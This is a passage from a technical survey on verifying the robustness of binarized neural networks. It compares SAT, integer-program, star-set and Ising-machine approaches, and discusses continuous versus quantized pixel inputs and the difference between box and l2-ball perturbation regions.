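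The solver CryptoMiniSat-BNN counts how many of each neuron's conditions are true and how many are still undecided. Suppose a neuron needs at least two of its three conditions to be true to output true, and its output must be false. Once one condition is true, the solver can conclude that the other two are false. If this later leads to a contradiction, the solver writes the reason into the proof, for example "conditions 1 and 3 cannot both be true", and names the neuron it comes from. The proof checker confirms the step by counting the conditions again. Yang, Tan and colleagues formally verified the checker down to its machine code.

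They compared this approach with two general-purpose solvers on 125 robustness queries whose answer is UNSAT, allowing each tool 500 seconds.

| Solver | Representation of a neuron | Queries solved | Proofs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | many Boolean clauses | 77 | 77 |
| RoundingSat | linear inequalities over bits | 123 | 67 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | one counting constraint | 125 | 124 |

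The new system was on average 9 times as fast as CaDiCaL and 18 times as fast as RoundingSat when the times include both solving and proof checking. Each figure covers only the queries that both systems completed. The new system was only 3 times as fast as RoundingSat at solving alone, so proofs that are quicker to check account for much of its advantage over RoundingSat.

The same team also certified estimates of how many inputs within a given distance change a network's answer. Their method adds random constraints, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to list. If n solutions remain after m such constraints, the estimate is n · 2ᵐ. With the settings in their experiments, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with at least 80% probability. The certificate lists the remaining solutions. To confirm that none are missing,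 the checker runs CryptoMiniSat-BNN again and validates the UNSAT proofs it produces.

This system certified 827 of 960 counts, while the earlier one, which translates neurons into clauses, certified 41. On the counts that both certified, the new system was 218 times as fast on average. That average comes from at most 41 counts, so the increase in coverage is the stronger result.

Certification also exposed a bug in CryptoMiniSat-BNN itself. When a neuron's output was false, the solver reversed the neuron's conditions but did not update the records it used to count them, so it derived incorrect conclusions. Yang, Tan and colleagues write that this error would have been hard to find through ordinary testing.

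A correct proof covers only the formula given to the solver. It applies to the trained network only if the formula encodes the network correctly, including the sign function's value at zero. Because the formula's inputs are bits, the proof does not cover a continuous range of pixel values.

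## Which verifiers accept continuous inputs, and why do others not?

Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues write that the SAT- and SMT-based verifiers for BNNs "are either incompatible with continuous input data or are restricted to" ℓ∞ perturbations. These are two separate limits, one on the values a single pixel may take and one on the shape of the perturbation region.

The extended Reluplex of Amir and colleagues accepts continuous inputs and restricts only the shape of the input region. Its variables are real numbers, so a pixel can take any value between its bounds. The input constraint P must consist of linear inequalities, which rules out the curved ℓ2 ball but not the ℓ1 ball. To describe an ℓ1 ball of radius r, one adds a variable tᵢ for each pixel and requires that tᵢ ≥ dᵢ and tᵢ ≥ −dᵢ, where dᵢ is the pixel's change, and that the tᵢ add up to at most r. Amir and colleagues tested only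 boxes, so the restriction to ℓ∞ comes from their experiments more than from their method.

The limit on pixel values comes from verifiers that translate the whole network into a Boolean formula. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues describe all SAT- and SMT-based tools this way, including the extended Reluplex of Amir and colleagues, as do Kim and Luedtke. The description is wrong for the extended Reluplex, which never converts real numbers into bits.

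### From a neuron to a count

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, show how to translate a sign neuron exactly into a Boolean formula. One of their examples is a neuron with two inputs, each −1 or +1. With its bias and batch normalization worked out, it outputs +1 when

x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.267

The difference x₁ − x₂ is always a whole number, so raising the threshold to −1 changes nothing. (This happens to be the test in the toy network.) Next, a Boolean variable p, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false, replaces each input through x = 2p − 1. The test becomes 2p₁ − 2p₂ ≥ −1, or p₁ − p₂ ≥ −0.5. Finally, "not p₂" has the value 1 − p₂, so adding 1 to both sides gives

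p₁ + (not p₂) ≥ 0.5

The left side is a count, so it must be at least 1. The neuron outputs +1 exactly when p₁ is true, p₂ is false, or both.

Any sign neuron with binary inputs reduces in this way to a cardinality constraint, which compares the number of true conditions with a fixed threshold. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues independently arrived at the same idea in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017). In their example, a neuron adds five products, of which three are +1 and two are −1. The sum is 2 · 3 − 5 = 1, so the output is +1. Without batch normalization, the threshold is half the number of products, rounded up, or 3 in this example.

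An ordinary SAT solver has no built-in way to count, so Narodytska and colleagues encode the count with extra variables. The variable r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i conditions hold. This is the case if r(i − 1, j) is true, or if condition i holds and r(i − 1, j − 1) is true. A neuron with n conditions and threshold D needs about n · D such variables. For networks with 500 hidden neurons, the formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

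### What a real-valued pixel breaks

Now let the inputs of the same neuron be real numbers, such as x₁ = −0.6 and x₂ = 0.6. The difference x₁ − x₂ is −1.2, which is above the threshold of −1.267, so the neuron outputs +1. If the threshold were rounded to −1, the neuron would output −1. The substitution also fails, because p₁ would have to be 0.2, which is neither true nor false.

No finite set of Boolean variables can represent every real value in a range. They can represent a grid of values, and eight variables are enough for a pixel with integer values from 0 to 255. But the bits stand for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, so a first-layer neuron would have to add binary numbers instead of counting how many conditions hold. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, write that encoding such arithmetic for a SAT solver typically makes the problem much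 more complex.

This difficulty arises only in the first layer, because every later block receives −1s and +1s. The designers of Boolean verifiers therefore changed the first layer's input.

### Coarser pixels

Before training, Cheng and colleagues reduced each handwritten-digit pixel to one bit and each traffic-sign pixel to three, which gave the traffic-sign networks 2,352 binary inputs. They then checked whether any combination of input bits gives two chosen labels, such as "stop" and "priority road", high scores at once, so their queries involve no perturbation region. For a network with three hidden layers of 500 neurons, their solver found inputs that gave both labels 40% of the maximum score. It took 31 minutes to prove that no input gives both 95%, and it timed out at 60%.

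They also made the formulas smaller. Because weights are binary, neurons in the same layer often share long stretches of identical weights, and so have the same count over each stretch. Computing each shared count only once halved the solving time in most cases, but lengthened the 31-minute proof to 41 minutes.

Narodytska and colleagues kept whole-number pixels in the query and added two layers at the front of the network, batch normalization and sign, which reduce each pixel to one bit by comparing it with a trained threshold. This lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most small changes to a pixel also leave its bit unchanged. For example, if a pixel's threshold is 90 and its value is 40, a change of 5 grey levels cannot flip the bit. The solver therefore only has to consider the pixels close enough to their thresholds to cross them.

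Even so, the faster search proved few images robust at larger radii. Of 200 digit images with photographic backgrounds, it proved 138 robust at a radius of 1 grey level, 21 at a radius of 3 and 4 at a radius of 5. At the two larger radii, it left more than 80 images undecided after five minutes on each.

Jia and Rinard's networks begin by dividing each pixel, a real number between 0 and 1, by a step size s and rounding the result to the nearest whole number. The steps they chose are much larger than 1/255, which would imitate ordinary image files. According to the supplementary material to *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), the step was 0.61 for handwritten digits and 0.064 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With a step of 0.61, a pixel has only three levels: 0 below 0.305, 1 between 0.305 and 0.915, and 2 above 0.915.

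The rounding boundaries are 0.61 apart, slightly more than twice the largest radius tested, 0.3. At that radius, a pixel ranges over an interval at most 0.6 wide, which contains at most one boundary. Although the pixel can take any real value in that interval, the rest of the network receives one of at most two values, and one Boolean variable can represent the choice.

A proof about such a network therefore covers every real-valued input in the box, because the encoding accounts for every level the rounding can produce. The tool can't handle a network that uses its pixels unrounded, such as the digit network of Amir and colleagues, but "incompatible with continuous input data" is too strong a description. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues are themselves more exact when they say that their own method needs no extra quantization step.

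The rounding also accounts for some of the robustness. A black pixel has the value 0, and at a radius of 0.3 it can rise only to 0.3, which still rounds to 0. Changes to black pixels therefore cannot affect the answer, and most pixels in a handwritten-digit image are black. The network really is robust to these changes, but verification with unrounded pixels would be harder at the same radius.

### The speed of counting

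Jia and Rinard modified the SAT solver MiniSat to keep each neuron as a single counting constraint. They report that this made verification more than a hundred times as fast as with the unmodified solver. Across the supplement's comparisons, which include other solvers, the speedup in average solving time ranged from 1.35 to 5,105 times, with a mean of 40. The certified solver CryptoMiniSat-BNN later also kept each neuron as a single constraint.

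They also found that their system was 338 to 2,441 times as fast as an exact verifier for real-valued networks of the same architecture. For the larger digit network at radius 0.1, their system averaged 0.11 seconds per image, compared with 157 seconds for the real-valued verifier. They took the real-valued times from an earlier paper by Xiao and colleagues, so the two sets of runs may have used different machines, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

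Faster verification did not always prove more images robust. For the larger networks on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 2/255, Jia and Rinard verified 30.5% of test images as both correctly labelled and robust for the binarized network, compared with 41.4% for the real-valued network. On digits at radius 0.3, the binarized network had the higher rate, 77.6% against 59.6%, partly because the verifier for the real-valued network ran out of time on 24% of the images.

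Much of the speed comes from how Jia and Rinard trained their networks. Weights of zero make verification easier, but the usual way of producing them leaves the convolution layers dense. Jia and Rinard trained a separate on-off switch for each weight, which spread the zeros more evenly. For a small digit-recognition network, this cut the average solving time from 756 seconds to 0.002. They also penalised large thresholds in the counting constraints. If a neuron outputs "true" only when at most b conditions hold, the solver can set the output to "false" once it has counted b + 1 that hold, which happens sooner when b is small.

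For the larger digit network, the penalty reduced the average solving time from 2,443 seconds to 0.005 seconds and the accuracy from 98.9% to 96.3%. Without the penalty, the same solver failed to finish within an hour on 65% of the test images. A solver may not be able to verify an existing BNN in milliseconds if the network was trained without these techniques.

### Integer programs

A mixed integer program requires only some of its variables to be whole numbers. This suits BNNs, because the pixels can remain real while each neuron's phase is 0 or 1. The closed encoding of Lazarus and Kochenderfer accepts any input region that a finite list of linear inequalities can describe, including ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls, and the inputs may be continuous or binary. It also covers partially binarized networks, since ReLU and max-pooling have similar encodings.

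Lazarus and Kochenderfer nevertheless reduced every pixel to black or white in their digit experiments. Their BNN queries took about 0.2 seconds on average, and they report a roughly tenfold speedup over ordinary networks. Their average times and verified accuracies for ordinary networks are identical to the figures from Xiao and colleagues that Jia and Rinard quote, so the BNN and ordinary-network times were probably measured on different machines.

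Some methods based on integer programs can't prove robustness. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2019) wrote the whole query as a mixed-integer program, but also proposed a faster heuristic. It sets a target at the last layer and works back to the input, solving a small program for each layer. As Kim and Luedtke point out, the heuristic can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists.

Kim and Luedtke's own method gives proofs only for images whose pixel values are multiples of 1/255. It accepts ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls through linear constraints and ℓ2 balls through a quadratic one. The encoding depends on this grid of pixel values because the midpoint rule also applies to the first layer, where it excludes every weighted sum between the two grid values on either side of a threshold. No image on the grid produces an excluded sum, but a continuous input can, just as it can fall into the gap left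 by SignSplit. Letting the pixels vary continuously without changing these constraints could therefore produce false proofs.

They improved on the standard formulation by making the choice of rival label part of a single program, where earlier methods solved a separate program for each of the nine rivals. They also added constraints before the main search, some fixing a single neuron's phase and others ruling out a combination of phases for two neurons. The table compares the effect of these constraints on 445 queries about nine networks that classify digits, with ℓ1 regions and a limit of one hour per query. All three versions in the table use the single program, and the times and case counts are geometric means.

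| Version | Time | Queries solved | Cases searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | 211.7 s | 376 | 9,228 |
| With fixed phases | 40.6 s | 388 | 78 |
| With fixed phases and pairs | 25.5 s | 431 | 7.3 |

Fixing phases accounts for most of the time saved, but the constraints on pairs account for most of the additional queries solved. These constraints help more in deeper networks. For the largest network, with four hidden layers, the average ℓ1 radius that the solver could prove safe rose from 2.17 with the single program to 3.88 with all the additions. Within a radius of 3.88, an attacker can turn three pixels from black to white and a fourth most of the way, or spread the same total change over the image. In a smaller experiment with boxes, the average provable ℓ∞ radius rose from 0.026 to 0.032 (about 8 grey levels).

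### Following the whole input set

Ivashchenko, Choi and colleagues (2023) compute the set of outputs that the allowed inputs can produce. They represent both the input and output sets as star sets. A star set contains every point equal to a centre plus a weighted combination of fixed directions, where the weights must satisfy linear inequalities. A box of continuous pixel values is a star set with one direction for each pixel. Weighted sums and batch normalization only move the centre and change the directions.

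At a sign neuron whose phase is open, an exact computation has to split the set in two. In the toy network, if x₁ lies between 1 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3, the inputs with x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1 lead to the output 2 and the rest lead to −2. Each open neuron can double the number of pieces, so this approach has the same exponential worst case as case splitting. A relaxation instead keeps one larger set that contains all the pieces.

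Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues single out this method because, "unlike most other methods", it allows continuous inputs. The extended Reluplex and the encoding of Lazarus and Kochenderfer also allow them. Kim and Luedtke note that the star-set work also uses the ℓ∞ norm.

### Ising machines

An Ising machine is hardware that searches for low-energy arrangements of many two-valued units. To use one, *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* turns the query into a single quantity to minimise, with a penalty for each rule of the network that an arrangement violates. For a sign neuron with three inputs, written as 0 or 1, the rule is

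2y + a = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

where a is an extra variable that must be 0 or 1. The right side can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and y is the leading digit of that number in binary. So y is 1 exactly when at least two inputs are 1. The penalty is the square of the difference between the two sides.

Every variable is binary, so the images must be black and white, and the perturbation region contains all images with at most a given number of flipped pixels. The largest digit network in these experiments has seven hidden neurons and 66% accuracy, and its query allowed up to 128 flips among 256 selected pixels. The best solver, which runs on ordinary computers, found counterexamples for all four network sizes. For an even smaller two-class network, a specialised Fujitsu chip found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, while Gurobi took 61 seconds. On the same query, the best result from a D-Wave quantum annealer satisfied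 only 356 of 1,273 constraints.

Such incomplete results can still be useful. In *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026) take the flipped pixels from an arrangement that breaks some of the rules, run the network on the resulting image and check whether the label changes. They project that their memory-based chip would converge 178 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

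These searches can only show that a network is not robust, although both papers use the word "verification". If an annealer finds no counterexample, either none exists or the search missed one. The methods are therefore closer to attacks than to solvers that return UNSAT.

| Method | Pixel values | Regions | Proves robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Reluplex (Amir and colleagues) | any real value | linear inequalities | yes |
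| Narodytska and colleagues | whole numbers, cut to one bit by the network | ℓ∞; ℓ1 possible | yes |
| Cheng and colleagues | one or three bits | all inputs | no radius; proves other properties |
| Jia and Rinard | any real value, rounded by the network | ℓ∞ | yes |
| Lazarus and Kochenderfer | any real value, or bits | linear inequalities | yes |
| Kim and Luedtke | multiples of 1/255 | ℓ1, ℓ∞, ℓ2 | yes |
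| Star sets (Ivashchenko and colleagues) | any real value | ℓ∞ | yes |
| Ising machines | one bit | number of flipped pixels | no |

### Is the grid enough?

A proof over an interval also covers every grid point inside it, but a proof over the grid doesn't cover the interval. One pixel is enough to show this. Let its value p be 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, with a radius of 2, and let two sign neurons have the pre-activations

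b₁ = p − 100.3 and b₂ = 100.7 − p

The output y is the sum of the two signs, and the query is whether y can be 2. The first neuron gives −1 and the second +1 at 98, 99 and 100, and the signs swap at 101 and 102. So y is 0 at all five whole numbers, and the query is UNSAT on the grid. It is SAT on the interval from 98 to 102, because both neurons give +1 at p = 100.5.

If the thresholds are instead 110.3 and 110.7, no real number between 98 and 102 makes both neurons positive, so the interval query is UNSAT. The grid query is also UNSAT, because 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 all belong to the interval.

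The example needs two neurons. If the radius of the box is a whole number of grey levels, the corners of the box are grid images. The weighted sum of a first-layer neuron is largest and smallest at corners, so each neuron can reach the same phases on the grid as on the interval, and only the combinations of phases can differ.

There is a good case for restricting inputs to the grid when a classifier reads 8-bit image files. No such file can contain the value 100.5, so the counterexample in the example cannot occur. With continuous inputs, a verifier would fail to prove a property that holds for every image the network will receive. The grid also provides the margins around first-layer thresholds that make a safe ε possible. On this view, Kim and Luedtke's restriction to multiples of 1/255 makes the query more accurate, whereas the fractional pixels in the traffic-sign benchmark make it less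 accurate.

Reducing pixels to one bit or three levels produces a much coarser grid than an image file uses, and that grid describes the real inputs only if the deployed network performs the same reduction. The networks of Narodytska and colleagues and of Jia and Rinard do, because the reduction is one of their layers. If a user removed that layer to regain some accuracy, the proof would no longer apply.

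Even for images, the input values a proof must cover depend on preprocessing. Software often shrinks a photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels. If it does not round the averages, the network can receive values between multiples of 1/255, and a proof restricted to those multiples does not cover them.

The case for continuous inputs is stronger for controllers, which work with distances, angles and speeds. Lazarus and Kochenderfer tested BNN versions of the aircraft collision-avoidance controller, including one that represents each input with 8 bits. If a distance runs from 0 to 60,000 feet, 8 bits leave steps of about 235 feet. A proof for this controller is valid in flight if the controller rounds its readings the same way, because every real distance then maps to a verified value. If the deployed controller uses unrounded distances, the proof doesn't cover those between steps, and the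 controller could fail at any of them.

In that experiment, the solver proved the safety property for the 8-bit network and found a violation in a network with full-precision inputs. Lazarus and Kochenderfer trained the two networks separately, so the violation may come from an input between the 8-bit grid points or from some other difference between the networks. They acknowledge that quantizing the inputs can change a controller's behaviour significantly, and that floating-point numbers would be a better model for some applications.

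One can combine the two kinds of query for image files. If the solver returns UNSAT on the continuous box, no image file in the box is a counterexample either. If it returns SAT, one can round the counterexample to the nearest image file and run the network on it. For an image with 784 pixels and weights of −1 or +1, rounding can shift a first-layer sum by up to 392 grey levels, although independent rounding errors would typically shift it by about 8. If the label still changes, the rounded image is also a counterexample. If it doesn't, a solver that works on the grid has to check whether any other image file in the box is one.

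## Why does an ℓ2 ball not fit, and what does a result on a box say about it?

The extended Reluplex cannot handle an ℓ2 ball because the input condition P must be written as linear constraints for Simplex to solve, and an ℓ2 ball needs a quadratic one. The sign function is not the cause, since the sign rules of Amir and colleagues only change a neuron's values or bounds and do not involve P. A ReLU network would have the same problem.

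### Linear and quadratic conditions

A box is the simplest region to describe because Reluplex already keeps a lower and an upper bound for every variable. A box around an image of 784 pixels sets 1,568 of these bounds and adds no variables or equations.

An ℓ1 ball involves absolute values. The original Reluplex program accepted only boxes, and Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, extended it to ℓ1 distances without touching its code. For a pixel's change d, they used the identity

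|d| = ReLU(2d) − d

If d is 3, the right side is 6 − 3 = 3, and if d is −3, it is 0 + 3 = 3. Each pixel needs one extra ReLU, so a digit image adds 784 ReLUs to a network that had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Carlini and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and ran 90 searches for each norm and network. On an ordinary network, Reluplex finished 38 searches for ℓ∞ and only 6 for ℓ1. On a network trained to resist attacks, it finished 81 for ℓ∞ and 64 for ℓ1. They attribute the lower ℓ1 counts to the added ReLUs and to the larger starting distances under ℓ1, which lengthened the binary search.

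The extra ReLUs look avoidable, because the encoding from the previous section, which bounds each |dᵢ| by a variable tᵢ, uses only linear inequalities. It allows tᵢ to be larger than |dᵢ|, but it is still correct, because if the tᵢ add up to at most r, so do the |dᵢ|. For 784 pixels this means 784 new variables and 1,569 inequalities, none of which require case splits. Integer programs can also minimise the ℓ1 distance, as *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) does for ReLU networks.

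The query can still be hard when the input condition is linear. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the smallest ℓ1 perturbation that changes a ReLU network's classification, where n is the number of neurons.

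For an ℓ2 ball of radius r, the condition is

d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ² ≤ r²

Even with auxiliary variables, a finite list of linear inequalities can describe only shapes with flat faces, and the ℓ2 ball has none. Weng and colleagues accordingly write that Reluplex does not easily generalise beyond the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 norms.

Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020) also note in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* that interval arithmetic is less effective for ℓ2. It keeps a separate range for each pixel, and these ranges are the same for a ball of radius r as for a box of radius r. A solver that starts from them therefore replaces the ball with the box before it reaches the first neuron.

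A solver that accepts quadratic constraints, such as the one used for Kim and Luedtke's integer program, can use the inequality for the ℓ2 ball unchanged.

### What the exchange format allows

Competition tools read P and Q from files in a shared format called VNN-LIB, whose first version added a further restriction. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, which would exclude even the ℓ1 ball. They say version 2.0 can handle nonlinear operations.

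Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give a different account. They say that the new version has the same arithmetic operations as the old one. The two statements are easier to reconcile given that version 1.0 had no formal syntax. Tool developers wrote their own parsers, and these accepted incompatible variants of the language, so a condition could be legal for one tool and not for another. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, and the grammar permits products of variables. A disc of radius 1 around the origin takes one line:

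`(assert (<= (+ (* X[0] X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])) 1.0))`

Benchmark designers had already worked around the old format by moving conditions that did not fit it into the network. For one benchmark in Ladner and colleagues' report, the condition linked inputs to outputs, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer. For another, about electrical power systems, they built quadratic and trigonometric formulas into the last part of the network.

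The same trick works for an ℓ2 ball. P becomes the box of radius r, an added part of the network computes d₁² + … + dₙ², and Q requires both the wrong label and an extra output of at most r². The query is now exactly the ℓ2 query, although the file contains only linear conditions. The solver still has to handle the squares, which are now computed inside the network.

Tools can't necessarily solve every query that can be written. In the 2026 competition, tools could read most files in the new format and fell back to the old version for files with unknown constructs. Four benchmarks came only in the new format. One of them, on adaptive cruise control, has 50 queries and "non_linear" in its name. α,β-CROWN scored 600 points on the six benchmarks of the secondary track, each worth at most 100, so it must have had the best result on this one. Vibecheck scored 574, so it must have earned at least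 74 there. But the report doesn't describe the benchmark yet, and the nonlinear part could be in the output condition. The image benchmarks whose descriptions name a norm, including the binarized traffic-sign networks, all use ℓ∞.

Finding out what a given tool accepts should become easier. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced that the standard defines named subsets of the language and a command that makes a verifier report what it supports. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports. Its sample search is for verifiers that support both the arithmetic class "POLY" and convolutions. An ℓ2 query on a BNN similarly needs a verifier that supports both quadratic arithmetic and the sign function.

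### What a box result implies

The ball of radius r around an input lies inside the box of radius r around it, because if the squares of the changes to its coordinates add up to at most r², no single change can exceed r. The ball also contains the box of radius r/√n, where n is the number of coordinates, because n squares of at most r²/n each add up to at most r². For an image of 784 pixels, that box has radius r/28.

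Verdicts carry over as follows:

- If the box of radius r is UNSAT, so is the ball of radius r.
- If the box of radius r/√n is SAT, so is the ball of radius r.
- If the box of radius r is SAT, the ball of radius r may be either.

These rules still hold when P also limits pixels to their valid range, since that removes the same inputs from both regions.

A single sign neuron shows the undecided case. Let the network be f = sign(1.5 − x₁ − x₂), let the original input be the origin, where f is +1, and let the radius be 1. The box contains (1, 1), where the pre-activation is −0.5 and f is −1, so the box query is SAT. On the disc, the maximum of x₁ + x₂ is √2 ≈ 1.414, reached when both coordinates are 1/√2. This is below 1.5, so the pre-activation stays positive and the disc query is UNSAT.

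| Region of radius 1 | Largest x₁ + x₂ | Smallest pre-activation | Largest safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box (ℓ∞) | 2 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Disc (ℓ2) | 1.414 | 0.086 | 1.061 |
| Diamond (ℓ1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The safe radius of the disc is √2 times that of the box, the largest ratio possible with two inputs. With n inputs, if ρ is the largest safe radius for boxes, the largest safe radius for balls is between ρ and √n · ρ.

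For images this interval is very wide. If a digit classifier is safe in boxes up to radius 0.1 and no further, its safe ℓ2 radius could be anything from 0.1 to 2.8. An ℓ2 change of 0.1 can move one pixel by a tenth of the brightness range, while a change of 2.8 can turn seven black pixels white. √n is about 111 for the largest traffic-sign network, which has 12,288 inputs, but only about 2.2 for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five. A box result on such a controller therefore comes close to answering the ℓ2 question too.

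The ℓ2 distance from the original input to a box counterexample is also an upper limit on the safe ℓ2 radius. Moving the counterexample back towards the original input and running the network along the way often lowers this limit with little computation. In the example, the point (1, 1) is at distance 1.414, but the answer stays wrong until both coordinates have fallen to 0.75, at distance 1.061. This is the exact safe radius here, but in a larger network the nearest counterexample usually lies in another direction.

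### Binary weights make the gap as wide as possible

The effect of the region's shape on a first-layer neuron has a simple formula. With weights w₁, …, wₙ and radius r, the largest possible shift in the weighted sum is

- r · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) for the box
- r · √(w₁² + … + wₙ²) for the ℓ2 ball
- r · (the largest |wᵢ|) for the ℓ1 ball

In each case the shift is r times a norm of the weights. For an ℓp ball, it is the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) begins its analysis of ReLU networks with this kind of formula. The method is built for ℓ2 balls and for ellipsoids, in which each input has its own scale, so it does not need to enlarge the region to a box at the start.

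When all n weights are −1 or +1, the three shifts are n · r, √n · r and r. With 784 pixels and a radius of 0.1, they are 78.4, 2.8 and 0.1. (Batch normalization multiplies all three by the same number.) Suppose a neuron's weighted sum minus its threshold is 10 on the original image. The neuron's phase can change within the box but not within the ball, so a solver that works with the ball has one fewer neuron to split on.

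For general weights, the box can shift the sum between 1 and √n times as far as the ball can. The ratio is 1 if a neuron depends on a single pixel, and √n if all the weights have the same magnitude. Binary weights do, so the ratio is √n for every fully connected neuron in a binarized first layer.

Other first layers have smaller ratios. A 3 × 3 convolution on a greyscale image reads nine pixels at a time, so its ratio is 3. In Amir and colleagues' digit network, the first sign neurons take their input from a merged layer whose weights vary in size. If these weights roughly follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 22 instead of 28.

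Comparing the regions at equal radius is a little unfair to the box, however, because a radius of 0.1 is a much smaller change under ℓ2. Enlarging the ball to radius √n · r makes its largest shift √n · √n · r = n · r, the same as for the box of radius r. Every first-layer neuron then has the same range in both regions, although this ball contains the box.

Some proofs for a box therefore also hold for the ℓ2 ball that encloses it. Suppose the first layer is fully connected with binary weights, and a verifier computes the range of each first-layer neuron separately, ignores the limits on pixel values, and derives UNSAT from those ranges alone. Its proof for the box of radius 0.1 then also holds for the ball of radius 2.8. Interval arithmetic gives proofs of this kind. A proof that relies on relations between neurons, such as the fact that two pre-activations share an input, does not transfer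 to the ball in this way.

### Only the first layer's signs matter

In a strictly binarized network, the layers after the first sign layer receive only −1s and +1s. If the first sign layer has m neurons, its output is a pattern of m signs, and two images that produce the same pattern get the same scores.

We call a pattern failing if the rest of the network turns it into an output that satisfies Q, and reachable if some input in the region produces it. The query is SAT exactly when some pattern is both failing and reachable. The shape of the region affects only which patterns are reachable.

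To check whether a pattern is reachable, write down one linear inequality for each first-layer neuron: w·x + b ≥ 0 if its sign is +1, and w·x + b < 0 if it is −1. For a box, a linear program determines whether any allowed input satisfies them all. For an ℓ2 ball, one minimises d₁² + … + dₙ² under the same inequalities and compares the result with r². This is a convex quadratic program, which, like a linear program, known algorithms solve in polynomial time. (A pattern at distance exactly r needs extra care, because the nearest point may lie at pre-activation 0, where the sign is already +1.)

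The check has to consider the whole pattern of signs. Suppose two first-layer neurons have pre-activations 0.8 − x₁ and 0.8 − x₂, the original input is at the origin, and the radius is 1. Either neuron alone can turn negative within the disc, at a distance just over 0.8. For both to be negative, x₁ and x₂ must both exceed 0.8, which puts the input more than √(0.64 + 0.64) ≈ 1.13 from the origin. The disc therefore contains no input that produces the pattern (−1, −1), but the box does, for example (1, 1).

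So moving from boxes to balls changes only one step of the procedure, where a quadratic program replaces a linear one. The search for failing patterns, which is the hard Boolean part, stays the same. One could therefore build a solver in which a SAT solver proposes a failing pattern and a quadratic program computes its distance. If the pattern is too far away, the quadratic program also identifies a set of neurons whose signs already force that distance, and the SAT solver can then exclude every pattern in which those neurons have those signs. In the example, it would exclude every pattern in which the two neurons are both negative.

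In partially binarized networks, real-valued signals may bypass the first sign layer or pass through ReLUs before it. The solver then has to fix the phases of neurons outside that layer too, which gives it more cases to check. Once all phases are fixed, the inputs again satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and the distance check is still a convex quadratic program.

### How many patterns, and how to search them

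With 50 first-layer neurons and 784 pixels, all 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) sign patterns may occur somewhere in the input space. Fewer patterns can occur with fewer input dimensions. Each neuron divides the input space along a hyperplane (a flat boundary), and 50 hyperplanes cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, few enough that a solver could check them all.

Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) use such a count for shallow ReLU networks in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*. They cut the input space with hyperplanes, enumerate the regions and solve one subproblem for each. The running time is polynomial in the number of neurons if the rest of the problem, including the number of inputs, is fixed. Their input conditions are linear, but the enumeration does not require this.

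For images, a solver should visit only regions near the original input. Fromherz and colleagues do this for ReLU networks. Their algorithm starts in the region that contains the original input and measures the distance from that input to each of the region's boundaries. For a boundary where w·x + b = 0, the ℓ2 distance is

|w·x + b| / √(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

which takes little more than one multiplication per input and runs well on graphics processors. If the distance is less than r, the region on the other side joins a queue. The algorithm then treats each queued region in the same way. In every region it also checks the decision boundary, where two labels tie.

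The formula measures the distance to the whole hyperplane, but only part of the hyperplane borders the region, so the true distance may be greater. The algorithm may therefore visit regions outside the ball, but it never skips one inside it. If the queue empties before the algorithm finds a decision boundary within the radius, the network is robust. If a decision boundary seems close enough, the algorithm finds the nearest point on its hyperplane and runs the network on that point. If the label changes or there is a tie, the point is a counterexample. If the label is unchanged, the point lies outside the region under examination, and the algorithm returns "unknown".

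Fromherz and colleagues thus give up some completeness to avoid solving a quadratic program in each region. Exact geometric methods solve a convex program in each region, and *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) bounds their running time by a constant times the number of regions times the time needed to solve one such program. The worst-case number of regions grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) also moves from region to neighbouring region, but uses linear programs to determine which regions are neighbours, which avoids detours through regions that only seem adjacent.

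All these methods are for ReLU networks, and such a search would be simpler for a strictly binarized network. The algorithm has to look for decision boundaries inside each region of a ReLU network because the scores vary there. A BNN's scores are constant in each region, so running the network once on the region's sign pattern gives the label for all of it. The distances would also be easier to compute. In a ReLU network, the hyperplanes of later neurons change from one region to the next, so Fromherz and colleagues can precompute only those of the first layer. Only the first layer's hyperplanes divide the input space of a strictly binarized network, so one calculation per neuron gives every distance the search needs. With n binary weights, that distance is the absolute difference between the neuron's weighted sum and its threshold, divided by √n.

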